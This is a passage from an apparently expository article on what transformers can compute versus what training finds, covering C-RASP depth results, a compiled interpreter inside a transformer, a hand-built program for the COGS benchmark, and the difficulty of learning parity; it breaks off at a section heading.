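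The following program checks whether parentheses match:

```
opens(i)  = number of positions j ≤ i that hold "("
closes(i) = number of positions j ≤ i that hold ")"
bad(i)    = opens(i) < closes(i)
errors(i) = number of positions j ≤ i where bad(j) is true
ok(i)     = opens(i) = closes(i) and errors(i) = 0
```

The string "())(" has equal numbers of both symbols but in the wrong order:

| | ( | ) | ) | ( |
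|---|---|---|---|---|
| opens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| closes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| bad | no | no | yes | no |
| errors | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ok | no | yes | no | no |

The answer is the last value of `ok`, so the program rejects the string. The program has depth 2 because `errors` counts positions using a value that depends on other counts.

Soft attention is well suited to counting because no head has to single out one position among thousands. A head that weights all earlier positions equally returns the fraction of them that hold "(", and comparing two fractions with the same denominator is equivalent to comparing the counts.

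*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proves that a C-RASP program of depth k can recognise a set of strings if and only if a fixed-precision transformer with k layers can recognise the same strings with a start token in front. One set of weights handles inputs of every length. "Fixed-precision" here means that the transformer rounds its numbers to a fixed number of bits, except for the sums and the division inside attention, where it rounds only the result. Without this exception, the attention weights would round to zero on long inputs. The theorem also assumes that the transformer has no position encodings and that each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

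The theorem fixes the number of layers but not their width. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) gives a sufficient width of twice the number of variables in the program, plus a constant. For translating a transformer into a related version of C-RASP, *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) gives a program size that grows exponentially with the transformer's width and with the cube of its precision. A feasibility proof avoids this growth because it only needs to translate from program to network.

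### Universality proofs

Other proofs show that some neural networks can carry out any computation at all, but they need stronger assumptions. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network, which feeds its own activity back into itself, can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The network's memory consists of stacks of bits, and one unit stores an entire stack as a fraction x. The operations are:

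- push a bit b: x becomes x/4 + (2b + 1)/4
- remove the top bit b: x becomes 4x − (2b + 1)

The proof stores a stack of bits as a single number x. Pushing a 1 onto an empty stack makes x equal to 3/4, and then pushing a 0 makes it 7/16. The top bit is 1 if x is at least 3/4 and 0 if x is between 1/4 and 1/2, so a simple unit can read it. But each bit on the stack takes up two binary digits of x, so a bfloat16 number can hold only four bits and a 32-bit floating-point number only twelve. The proof therefore applies only to a network with unlimited precision.

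Pérez and colleagues proved in 2019 that a transformer with a decoder loop is universal too. Their network writes out each step of the computation, so it doesn't need to store all its memory in one number. But the proof uses hard attention, and the precision it needs for positions still grows with the number of steps.

*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou and colleagues, 2023) uses a third approach. The input contains both a program and the memory it works on, and a loop repeatedly applies the same few layers to it. The weights implement a simple processor and stay the same for every program. The length of the input limits the memory. The loop also passes whole vectors from one round to the next, which an ordinary language model doesn't do.

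Newer work puts more emphasis on efficiency. The transformer in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) writes each changed memory cell to its output, bit by bit, with the cell's address in front. To read a cell, it finds the most recent entry for that address. Four attention layers are enough to identify the current instruction and fetch everything it needs. Multiplying two w-bit numbers takes w rounds of about w tokens each, so a single 64-bit multiplication takes thousands of tokens.

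### Percepta's interpreter

Percepta, an AI company, announced the most ambitious construction of this kind on 11 March 2026. Its *Field Notes* (2026) describes "a computer inside a transformer" that runs arbitrary C programs for millions of steps. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) explains how it works. An ordinary compiler first translates the C program into WebAssembly, a simple instruction set that web browsers also use. The transformer receives these instructions as tokens and executes them one at a time, writing at most five tokens for each.

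The network has seven layers, and each position's vector has 36 entries, split evenly among 18 heads. The published dimensions imply about 64,000 weights, not counting the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. Two entries per head are enough because the heads that find memory cells use the (2j, −j²) keys described above. Other heads average the changes to quantities such as stack height, and multiplying that average by the number of tokens so far gives the total.

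Two-entry keys also make the network fast. Each key is a point in a plane, and the key with the highest score is the point furthest in the direction of the query. A suitable data structure can find this point without checking every key, so the search time grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor. Given a correct Sudoku-solving program, the network solved a famously hard puzzle in under three minutes.

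Percepta almost certainly compiled the network's weights rather than training them, though its announcement is unclear. One sentence says "the model learns an interpreter whose behavior is encoded in its weights", but the next mentions "the compilation machinery we built for generating those weights". *Can LLMs Be Computers - Embedding a VM inside an LLM*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, took this to mean that Percepta had trained the network, but gave no evidence. Percepta's own description of its software, transformer-vm, is "Compile programs directly into transformer weights". *MLX Python port of Percepta's transformer-vm*, which describes an unfinished translation of the software for another system, lists "analytical weight construction" among the parts still to do.

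Calculating a network's weights directly, without training, is enough to make it run programs, at least on a small scale. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) describes an independent rebuild by a software architect and an AI system, who worked from the announcement alone. They calculated 964 weights to implement twelve instructions, and the network's output matched a conventional interpreter's token for token on every test program. Their attempts to train a network for the same job stalled on arithmetic.

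Percepta's demonstration proves feasibility only for a small transformer with hard attention. If the interpreter's weights are correct, the network will run any program correctly as long as the arithmetic stays accurate. This guarantee covers far more inputs than a benchmark could, since a new task needs only a new program in the input. However, the Sudoku answers are correct because somebody wrote a correct solver, and the demonstration doesn't show that a language model could write such a solver or learn to execute it.

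Hard attention is also a substantial assumption here. The announcement shows the code of a standard PyTorch transformer, which uses softmax, but the fast method relies on finding the single best key. With softmax and the keys as given, the right memory cell would get only about half the weight, because its neighbours score only 1 less. Multiplying the scores by a large constant would fix that, but programs also write to the same cell repeatedly, and the head must retrieve the latest entry. Yang, Strobl and colleagues break such ties by subtracting 1/j from the score at position j. After a million tokens, the scores of two neighbouring entries would then differ by about 10⁻¹², too small a difference for 32-bit numbers near 1 to represent. Percepta may have a better method, but a run of millions of steps with hard attention doesn't show that the same weights would work with softmax.

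Later projects have put similar machinery into existing language models. Besides QwenPU, Chawla and Dhiman list a processor in Qwen3.5-2B that executes instructions in several parallel lanes, and a compiled file system.

### Proving that no weights exist

A failed attempt at a construction doesn't rule out a cleverer one, so proving impossibility takes a separate argument. That argument has to identify a property that holds for every setting of the weights and show that it is incompatible with the task.

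For example, a one-layer transformer that has no position encodings and gives its answer at the last position cannot recognize the set of strings that consist of one or more a's followed by one or more b's. This set includes "aabb" but not "abab". Both strings end in b, and in both the head at the last position takes a weighted average over two a's and two b's. Identical tokens have identical vectors, so their order makes no difference. The network therefore gives the same answer to both strings, whatever its weights, and must be wrong about one of them. A second layer makes the task possible, because the first layer can mark every a that comes after a b and the second can check that no a is marked.

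Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang extend this to any depth, using strings of alternating blocks of a's and b's that start with a. They prove that a fixed-precision transformer with k + 1 layers can recognise the strings with exactly k + 1 blocks, and that no such transformer with k layers can.

Because of the match with C-RASP, the proof only has to rule out programs of depth k. It treats a string as a path across a grid that moves right for each a and up for each b. Each innermost comparison of counts is a straight line that separates the points where the comparison is true from those where it is false. A program has only finitely many such lines, so a large enough grid contains a big rectangle that none of them crosses. Inside the rectangle these comparisons never change, so constants can replace them, which lowers the program's depth by one. The proof fixes the beginning and end of the string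 so that the path passes through the rectangle. Repeating this leaves a program of depth 1, which can't detect the order of the symbols in the middle. Swapping a block of a's with a block of b's there changes the number of blocks from k + 1 to k + 3 but doesn't change the program's answer.

Training results follow the predicted boundary closely. The experiments used a slightly easier task, predicting which symbols may come next, for which k layers are enough for k + 2 blocks but not k + 3. Six blocks should therefore need four layers. Trained transformers with one to four layers scored 10%, 8%, 37% and 100%. With ten blocks, which should need eight layers, a seven-layer network still scored 77%. This is consistent with the theorem, which only implies that such a network must fail on some strings, possibly very long ones, and the test strings had at most 400 symbols.

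Impossibility proofs also rest on idealised assumptions. The one-layer argument above assumes there are no position encodings. It fails with them, because an a at position 2 then has a different vector from an a at position 3. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang use a different set of strings to prove a similar result for several common encodings, including RoPE. They left encodings out of their experiments because they expect that, with encodings, the limitation would appear only on extremely long inputs.

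## What did the hand-built program for the COGS language tasks show?

The case against transformers on COGS rested on scores rather than on a proof of this kind. Successive networks failed the same three parts of the benchmark, and some researchers concluded that the task needs a kind of processing that transformers lack. Bruns's program is a counterexample to that conclusion. It is harder to tell whether the networks that failed could have done the task, because nobody knows how large a transformer the program needs.

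### COGS and its structural splits

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, generated their benchmark from a small grammar of English. The task is to translate each sentence into a logical form. For "The dog in a box ate the cake", the correct answer is

```
*dog(x_1) ; *cake(x_7) ; dog.nmod.in(x_1,x_4) AND box(x_4)
AND eat.agent(x_5,x_1) AND eat.theme(x_5,x_7)
```

The numbers are word positions, starting from 0, and a star stands for "the". The agent is the eater, the theme is what it eats, and `nmod` links the dog to the box.

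The training set has 24,155 examples. Trained transformers get about 96% right on 3,000 test sentences from the same grammar. The generalization set is much harder. It has 21 splits of 1,000 sentences, and each contains something deliberately left out of the training data.

Eighteen of the splits are lexical, meaning that a known word appears in a new role. "Hedgehog", for instance, is only ever a subject in training and becomes an object in the split. The other three are structural:

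- In the subject split, prepositional phrases modify subjects ("The cake on the table burned"). In training they modify only objects ("Noah ate the cake on the plate").
- In the prepositional recursion split, phrases like "in the bottle on the table" are nested 3 to 12 deep. Training stops at depth 2.
- The clause recursion split does the same with clauses like "Emma said that Noah knew that".

Kim and Linzen's transformer scored 35% on the full generalization set and nearly 0% on these three splits. Making it five times larger didn't help. On the two recursion splits, about 90% of the errors were answers that ended too early. The longest correct answer in those two splits has 480 tokens, compared with 153 in training.

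### ReCOGS and the two scoring rules

Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, suspected that much of the failure came from the notation. The numbers in COGS are word positions, so a network trained on short sentences gets no training on the higher numbers. When they joined existing training examples end to end, which made the answers longer without nesting anything more deeply, accuracy on both recursion splits rose sharply. Removing the meaningless prefix "x _" also raised a transformer's accuracy on one lexical split from 62.4% to 81.1%.

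ReCOGS includes these changes and some others. The dog sentence becomes

```
* dog ( 1 ) ; box ( 4 ) ; * cake ( 7 ) ; nmod . in ( 1 , 4 )
AND eat ( 5 ) AND agent ( 5 , 1 ) AND theme ( 5 , 7 )
```

The standard version of ReCOGS replaces the positions with random numbers. Bruns wrote the program for a variant called ReCOGS_pos, which keeps the positions and is also easier for trained networks. On the subject split, the two-layer transformer of Wu and colleagues averages 4.5% with random numbers and, in Bruns's runs, 19.7% with positions.

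COGS requires an exact match with the reference. Under the ReCOGS rule, called Semantic Exact Match, the parts of an answer can be in any order, and the numbers can differ as long as a one-to-one renaming makes the parts match those of the reference. A network that wrote 30 in place of every 1 in the dog sentence would still be right. If it wrote 30 in the `dog` part but left the 1 in the `agent` part, it would be wrong, because the dog would no longer be the one that ate.

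### The argument for trees

Linguists usually treat "the dog in a box" as a noun phrase that contains a smaller noun phrase, "the dog". A system with this rule can merge the whole phrase into a single unit, whether it is a subject or an object. "The dog in a box ate the cake" then has the same shape as "The dog ate the cake". Applying the rule repeatedly handles nesting and produces a tree of phrases within phrases.

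Kim and Linzen suggested that tree-structured models "may provide a better inductive bias", meaning a better built-in tendency to learn the right rule. Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues made a stronger claim in *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022). They compared two parsers that assemble meanings by compositional rules with every published sequence-to-sequence model, the class of network that reads one string and writes another. One parser, the AM parser, scored 98.4% on the generalization set when trained on an enlarged training set. No sequence-to-sequence model reached 88%, and the gap came mainly from the structural splits.

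Weißenhorn and colleagues also tried to rule out other explanations. They trained BART, a pretrained transformer, to output syntax trees instead of meanings, and it failed. It also failed at the original task when they added syntactic information to its input. They concluded that "structural generalization requires structure-aware models".

Yao and Koller (2022), in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, traced the weakness to the decoder. BART's encoder preserved the structure of the sentence, but its decoder didn't use that structure to generalize. When the decoder's task was simple enough, sequence-to-sequence models did as well as the structure-aware ones.

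### One sentence through the program

Bruns's program begins with a hand-written table that lists the possible grammatical types of every word:

| position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word | The | dog | in | a | box | ate | the | cake |
| type | determiner | noun | preposition | determiner | noun | verb, object optional | determiner | noun |

Some words have several types. "Liked", for example, has four verb types, so the program keeps four sequences for verb types and one for parts of speech. A transformer could store the same information in its word vectors.

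The program then compares the types with 19 fixed patterns. Each describes one arrangement of a verb and its noun phrases, such as "noun phrase, verb, noun phrase" or "noun phrase, was, verb, by, noun phrase". A noun phrase here is a name or a determiner with a noun. The patterns check what comes before and after the verb but don't require it to be next to the verb, so "in a box" doesn't prevent a match. The dog sentence matches the first of these two patterns, in which the agent comes before the theme; the second has the reverse order.

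To fill these roles, the program numbers the nouns from left to right but skips any noun phrase that directly follows a preposition. The dog is noun 1 and becomes the agent, and the cake is noun 2 and becomes the theme. If the program counted the box, the box would be noun 2 and would become the theme instead of the cake.

This masking rule is what gets the program through the subject split, but Bruns added it because of the training data. They contain sentences such as "Isabella forwarded a box on a tree to Emma", where "a tree" stands between two nouns that the verb needs. (Bruns also used the rule to predict which errors trained networks make.)

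The decoder loop writes the answer, one token per run. In each run the program counts what the output already contains and works out what comes next:

| nouns and verbs written | roles written | modifiers written | next part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | `* dog ( 1 ) ;` |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | `box ( 4 ) ;` |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | `* cake ( 7 ) ;` |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | `eat ( 5 ) AND` |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | `agent ( 5 , 1 ) AND` |
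| 4 | 1 | 0 | `theme ( 5 , 7 ) AND` |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | `nmod . in ( 1 , 4 )` |

Within a part, the program finds the next token by counting how many it has already written. The whole answer takes more than forty runs, and the simulator repeats the pattern matching in each one, while a real encoder-decoder would do it once, in the encoder. The modifier comes last here and earlier in the reference answer, but Semantic Exact Match ignores the order.

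The program handles deeper nesting by repeating the same loop more times, without new rules. In "the dog in a box on a table", it takes the prepositions one by one and links the noun before each to the noun after it. Twelve nested phrases produce twelve modifier parts. The program handles clauses with "that" similarly, one at a time. Bruns calls the program flat because it never merges "the dog in a box" into a unit.

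### The scores

In the second version of the paper, Bruns reports scores for this program and for another that produces the original COGS notation. The ReCOGS program got all 3,000 test sentences right and scored 100% on all 18 lexical splits. The COGS program missed one test sentence. On the structural splits, the results in percent were:

| | subject split | prepositional recursion | clause recursion |
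|---|---|---|---|
| COGS, trained transformer of Kim and Linzen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| COGS, hand-built program | 100 | 98.4 | 99.9 |
| ReCOGS_pos, trained two-layer transformer | 19.7 | 40.2 | 52.4 |
| ReCOGS_pos, hand-built program | 92.2 | 100 | 100 |

The COGS program missed 24 of the 21,000 generalization sentences. Its vocabulary lacks the two nouns that are missing from the main training file, and any sentence with an unknown word counts as wrong. Those nouns occur in 22 sentences, so they probably explain nearly all the misses. They would also explain why 16 of the 24 misses are in prepositional recursion, where sentences contain the most nouns.

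The ReCOGS program's only weak score, 92.2%, is on the split where trained networks do worst. Bruns believes the 78 errors come from a mistake made in the rush to write the original program in two weeks, not from a limit of the approach. That belief alone would be weak evidence, but the COGS program uses the same flat patterns and masking rule, and it got all 1,000 of these sentences right at the first attempt under the stricter scoring rule, so the approach can handle them. The ReCOGS program itself proves feasibility only for the 922 sentences it gets right.

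The errors do have one reassuring side. If Bruns had adjusted the program until it passed the subject split, they would presumably be gone.

### What 1,000 out of 1,000 means

Bruns gives each perfect score on a split a 95% confidence interval of 99.63% to 100%. The lower end is the success rate p at which a run of 1,000 correct answers would have a probability of only 2.5%:

p^1000 = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/1000) ≈ 0.9963.

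A program that fails on one sentence in 270 could therefore get all 1,000 sentences right, but this is unlikely. The same calculation for the 3,000 test sentences gives 99.88%.

The interval allows for chance in the choice of the 1,000 sentences, treating them as random draws from the grammar that generated the split, so it doesn't extend to English sentences outside that grammar. The trained transformer's 19.7% has a spread of 6.1 points, which measures how much 20 networks differ when their training starts from different random weights. The program has no such spread because it has no random start and always gives the same answer for a given sentence.

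If the set of inputs D is the 1,000 sentences in the split, a feasibility proof doesn't need the interval, because the program is right on every one. The interval is not enough if D is everything the grammar can generate, because feasibility allows no exceptions. Reading the code can provide part of the missing proof. Bruns points out that the program treats all common nouns alike, so if it is right on "Liam drew the cat", it must also be right on "Liam drew the dog". This argument doesn't work for a trained network, which may treat the two words differently.

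A generalization split tests whether a trained network can extend what it learned to something its training examples don't contain. The hand-built program had no training, so the sentences in the split are no different from any others for it, and a perfect score means only that the program is correct on them.

This matters most for the lexical splits, where the network has to work out how to use a word like "hedgehog" from very few examples, sometimes only one. The program's table already lists the word as a noun, so the program doesn't have to generalize. Bruns acknowledges this and makes no claim about how a network would learn the table.

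The structural scores are more informative, because Bruns took the patterns and the masking rule from training sentences. They show that rules that fit the training data can also be right on the splits. But Bruns chose those rules by hand, already knowing English and which splits networks fail.

### Are trees necessary?

Bruns's program translates the COGS sentences correctly without building trees, which refutes the claim that no system can. The size of the equivalent transformer doesn't matter here, because the claim is about the method.

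The hand-built program learned nothing, so it leaves open the weaker claim that trees help a network learn. Kim and Linzen wrote about inductive bias, which concerns what a network learns from limited data. The conclusion of Weißenhorn and colleagues can also be read as a claim about learning, that a model without built-in structure won't generalize from the COGS training set. Their evidence supports this reading much better than the stronger one, since all of it comes from trained models.

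The refutation also depends on how simple COGS is. Every prepositional phrase modifies the noun directly before it, and all nesting extends to the right, so the program can skip some nouns and go through the rest in order. A defender of trees could fairly reply that the masking rule performs the one function of a tree that this grammar requires.

Centre embedding would be a harder test. In "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit escaped", the verbs match the nouns in reverse order, and no prepositions mark which nouns to skip. Bruns's program has no patterns for relative clauses, so its success on COGS doesn't show that a flat method could handle such sentences.

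### Learning or capability?

Bruns's other conclusion, that the problem is "learning not capability", is about particular trained networks, so the program's size relative to theirs matters. The two-layer baseline has about 4.3 million parameters, but the program's size is unknown.

The published code gives a rough idea of how many layers the program needs. To recognise "The guest smiled", the program finds a determiner with a noun, marks the position after the pair, checks whether that position holds the right type of verb, and then reports the match to all positions. Each step is an `aggregate` that uses the result of the previous one. By the counting rule of Weiss and colleagues, the code as written takes at least four layers for this alone, and the baseline's encoder has two. A tidier version could need fewer, because the third step uses only one position, so a feed-forward part could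 do it, and the decoder could do the last step. Bruns also thinks that many steps could be merged. The program might still fit the baseline, but nobody has shown that it does.

Deeper networks provide some indirect evidence. Bruns trained the baseline with three and four layers, and it scored 16.2% and 19.3% on the subject split, no better than with two. Petty and colleagues, whom Bruns cites, tested networks with up to 32 layers on the original COGS and still found scores near zero on structural splits. If the program fits into 32 layers, which seems likely but is unproven, those networks failed at something they had the capacity to do.

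The best evidence about whether the baseline is large enough comes from training, which tests this more directly than the hand-built program does. Wu and colleagues added sentences such as "A leaf painting the spaceship froze" to the COGS training data, so that their two-layer transformer saw subjects with a different kind of modifier. When they wrote these modifiers with the same `nmod` symbol that prepositional phrases use, the score on the subject split rose from 0% to 82.7%, although the training data still contained no prepositional phrases in subjects. Since a network must be able to represent what it has learned, two layers are enough for most of the split, but this result doesn't show whether they are enough for the remaining 17%.

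It also suggests that blaming "learning" is too broad, because the architecture and training method stayed the same and only the data changed. Wu and colleagues note that the original data fit two rules equally well. One allows prepositional phrases on any noun, and the other allows them only on objects. A learner that picks the second rule still fits the examples it saw, so the split is arguably unfair. Bruns's program can't help decide whether it is, because Bruns knew which rule was correct on the benchmark.

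Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, blame the data more firmly. They argue that lexical splits look easy and structural ones hard because COGS contains many different words but very few ways of building a phrase. When they added more ways of building noun phrases to the training data, performance on the subject split improved. They still consider the split a reasonable test, but think it premature to blame the transformer.

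### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent work often uses SLOG, a 2023 extension of COGS with 17 structural splits, including relative clauses, questions and centre embedding. Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, presents a new system and compares it with the results from the original SLOG paper. These are some of the scores, in percent, with nesting from depth 5 to 12:

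| | prepositional phrase in subject | nested prepositional phrases | nested clauses | centre embedding | all 17 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| transformer without pretraining | 0.0 | 13.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 27.1 |
| T5 (pretrained) | 0.8 | 16.6 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 40.6 |
| LLaMA (pretrained) | 28.9 | 20.6 | 12.1 | 0.0 | 40.1 |
| AM parser | 57.6 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 70.8 |
| Wei's system | 0.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67.3 |

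The AM parser does very well on nesting, but it gets only a little over half of the subject sentences right, despite its tree-building rules. Such rules are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for success on this split.

Wei's system learns its rules rather than having them written by hand. It feeds the output of a pretrained encoder into a small network that repeatedly updates each word's state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. But the training targets come from parse trees, so the system gets its structure from the data. Wei scores the system by whether it assigns the right grammatical type to every word, because those types almost always determine the logical form.

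The system scored 0% on subjects in all ten training runs. Wei attributes this to the training data, where modifiers appear only to the right of the verb. Within each finer grammatical pattern Wei examined, the system got every sentence right or every sentence wrong, so its intermediate scores on some SLOG splits come from mixing patterns it can handle with patterns it can't.

The scores for T5 and LLaMA are from 2023 and are a poor guide to the much stronger language models of 2026. According to Moisio and colleagues, Jabbar and colleagues found in 2025 that pretrained language models have no trouble with the subject split. The text these models are trained on already contains many subjects with prepositional phrases, so only the particular words are new. The same is true of T5 and LLaMA, which still did badly, perhaps because reading a phrase in English is easier than writing its logical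 form, or because the models and set-ups differ. Either way, a pretrained model's high score on this split is weak evidence that it can generalize to new structures, since its training text already included this one.

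## If the right weights exist, will training find them?

The networks that failed on COGS may have been too small for Bruns's program, so their failure is weak evidence about training. Parity is a clearer case because researchers know exact weights for a small transformer that computes it and have trained transformers of nearly the same shape.

### A transformer for parity

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer encoder that decides whether a string of any length has an odd number of 1s. The encoder counts the 1s, marks the position whose number equals that count, and checks whether that position is odd or even, regardless of which symbol is there.

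A start token occupies position 0, and n is the length including this token. Besides the token itself, the vector at position i initially holds i/n and a number that is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones. The network then takes three steps:

1. A head in the first layer reads all positions equally. Averaging the ones gives k/n, and averaging an entry that is 1 only at the start token gives 1/n.
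2. The feed-forward part at position i computes ReLU(k − i − 1) − 2·ReLU(k − i) + ReLU(k − i + 1), with everything divided by n. The result is 1/n at position k and 0 everywhere else.
3. Two heads in the second layer average these marks. One gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even positions. The network subtracts the second average from the first, and the answer is "odd" if the difference s is positive.

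For the string "101", n is 4 and k is 2:

| position i | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| token | start | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(k − i − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(k − i) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(k − i + 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| mark, before dividing by n | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The mark is at position 2, so s is negative and the answer is "even".

The answer is always right, but the network becomes less confident as strings get longer. When n is even, the size of s is 2·tanh(c)/n², where c controls how strongly the two heads prefer their positions. One factor of 1/n comes from the height of the mark, and the other comes from averaging a single mark over n positions. Hahn's lemma requires the score to shrink at least as fast as 1/n, and this construction shrinks even faster. With c = 1, the network gives a string with an odd number of ones these probabilities of being odd:

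| n | probability of "odd" |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.524 |
| 100 | 0.50004 |
| 1,000 | 0.5000004 |

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends on these probabilities. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer, so guessing gives a loss of 1 bit per string. At n = 1,000, the correct network's loss is also almost exactly 1 bit, so minimizing the loss barely favors it over a network that ignores its input.

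Layer normalisation can solve this problem. It divides each vector by the standard deviation of its entries, which can turn a tiny s into a number of fixed size. Chiang and Cholak prove that this can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero at every length. But real software adds a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, and the loss then still climbs towards 1 bit as strings get longer.

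Both versions ran with perfect accuracy on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. Their least standard part is the position entry i/n, which depends on the length of the whole string. A later construction, *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025), avoids that dependence but needs a third layer.

### Training the same kind of network

Chiang and Cholak then trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same position encodings. These networks did not learn parity, and trying many other settings did not help.

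Size is an unlikely explanation. The trained networks had 16 entries per vector. The construction has nine, or 18 with layer normalisation, because that version stores each number together with its negative. But it never uses one of the nine, the entry that marks a 0, so 16 are probably enough. The networks that Altabaa and colleagues could not train on parity were much larger, with four layers and 256 entries per vector.

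Chiang and Cholak varied a single weight, the one that produces k/n, to show why gradient descent would struggle to find their solution. The correct value is 1. If the weight is 1 + δ, the network marks position (1 + δ)k. Once δk exceeds one half, most of the mark is on the neighbouring position, which has the opposite parity. For a string with 500 ones, the answer becomes wrong when the weight passes 1.001, right again at 1.003, wrong again at 1.005, and so on. The loss rises and falls so quickly that its slope does not indicate where the correct value is.

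The task itself also makes training harder, because partial solutions don't lower the loss. If the bits are random, knowing all but one of them still leaves the parity equally likely to be even or odd, so a network that correctly tracks 99 bits out of 100 has no lower loss than one that tracks none.

Chiang and Cholak also trained transformers on an easier task, deciding whether a string starts with a 1. The networks learned it, but those trained on strings of length 10 did barely better than guessing at length 1,000. This happened because soft attention gives some weight to every position, which leaves less for the first symbol as the string gets longer. Multiplying the attention scores by log n fixed the problem for every training length they tried. The same change slightly improved a translation system trained on short sentences and tested on long ones.

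### Why correct weights are isolated

The badly behaved weight reflects a more general problem. Hahn and Rofin (2024) prove in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that any transformer encoder for parity is similarly fragile on long inputs if its vectors have more than 12 times as many entries as it has layers.

Their explanation starts with a task's sensitivity to its input. For a given string, sensitivity is the number of bits that would each change the right answer if flipped alone. Averaged over all 101-bit strings, it is 101 for parity, about 8 for majority (whether most bits are 1), and 1 for whether the first bit is 1.

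A head that averages over n positions passes on only about 1/n of a change in one bit. Flipping any bit reverses the parity, so something must magnify that change. Large weights can do part of this, but with fixed weights the rest has to come from layer normalisation, whose squared magnification must on average grow roughly like √n. Layer normalisation divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries, so it magnifies the vector strongly only if the entries are nearly equal. A small random change to the weights makes the entries less equal, so the magnification falls sharply and the network computes something much less sensitive than parity.

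Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility by adding a small random change to all the weights and averaging the squared change in the output. If the outputs are +1 and −1, then on long inputs this average is at least about

(average sensitivity) / n,

minus a term that shrinks exponentially as the vectors get wider. This holds however small the change to the weights is, as long as the inputs are long enough. For parity the bound is about 1, which is also the squared error of a network that always outputs 0. For majority and the first bit, it goes to zero as n grows, so the theorem predicts no such difficulty.

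Hahn and Rofin's experiments used strings of 4 to 30 bits. Fragility rose steadily with length for parity and was orders of magnitude lower for the other tasks. At length 25, they averaged the results of 39 runs that learned parity, in which fragility jumped at the same moment as the loss fell to zero. They discarded the failed runs, so the results don't show how often training works, but the successful runs show that transformers can sometimes learn parity on short strings of a fixed length.

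These successes also show how far the theorem reaches. It describes the surroundings of the correct weights, not the path that training takes, and a narrow target is not necessarily out of reach. The theorem is more convincing as an explanation of why parity doesn't generalize to longer strings. Even if training gets very close to weights that work at every length, the remaining error will matter at some length. (The difficulty disappears if the network may write out intermediate steps.)

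When more than one function fits the training examples, transformers also tend to learn less sensitive ones, whose output reacts less to changes in single bits. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on random functions of 10 bits, showing them between 128 and 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. Across all 1,024 inputs, the learned functions were less sensitive than the true functions.

High sensitivity is better evidence that training will fail than low sensitivity is that it will succeed. Altabaa and colleagues compared predictions based on sensitivity with training results on nine tasks, using test inputs of the same lengths as the training inputs. The predictions were right on six tasks. For the other three, sensitivity gave no reason to expect failure, but the networks failed to learn them. The networks did learn parity over a few fixed positions in a long string, which has low sensitivity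 because most of the bits don't affect the answer.

### What random weights almost never compute

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* calls parity "provably unlearnable" on long inputs. The theorem behind this is about randomly drawn weights, and it has the following premises:

- The network is an encoder with softmax attention. Its number of layers L and its vector width D don't change with the input length N.
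- The token vectors and position encodings are fixed, and the encoding of a position doesn't depend on N.
- All other weights come from a uniform distribution over a closed, bounded region whose boundary has zero volume. A normal distribution with mean zero and a small enough variance also works.
- Layer normalisation uses ε = 0.
- An answer counts only if the output is at least ξ for "yes" or at most −ξ for "no", where ξ is a fixed positive margin.

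Then, with probability 1, there is some length beyond which the network always has at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

inputs of sensitivity zero, meaning inputs on which no single flip changes the answer. With D = 512 and L = 6, the exponent is about 37.6. Parity has no such inputs, since every flip changes the answer. A random network therefore almost surely fails at parity on all sufficiently long inputs.

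The reason is again the magnification, which is strong only when all D entries of a vector are nearly equal. Random weights rarely produce such vectors, especially when D is large. Without strong magnification, flipping one bit moves the output by an amount that shrinks towards zero, and an output that moves by less than 2ξ can't cross the margin.

However, the theorem doesn't prove that training fails, because trained weights are not random draws. Training can end up at a set of weights that has zero volume. For example, when points lie exactly on a line, only one slope and one intercept are correct, yet gradient descent reliably approaches them. The paper does give reasons to think that the result carries over to trained networks, which make the conclusion plausible for parity but don't prove it. It cites work linking how well a trained network generalizes to the volume of weights that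 compute the target, and in its own experiments the preference for low sensitivity persisted after training.

The theorem also rules out the first-bit task, since flipping the first bit always changes the answer. But every network the researchers trained on this task, with strings of length 100, learned it perfectly. The theorem may therefore take effect only at lengths far beyond those used in practice, and it can't explain by itself why networks fail at parity at length 100 but succeed at the first-bit task.

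When ε is above zero, as in real software, the paper proves the stronger result that no weights can keep a fixed margin on long enough inputs unless the answer is the same for every input of that length. At extreme lengths, then, no such weights exist for better training to find.

### When the loss prefers other weights

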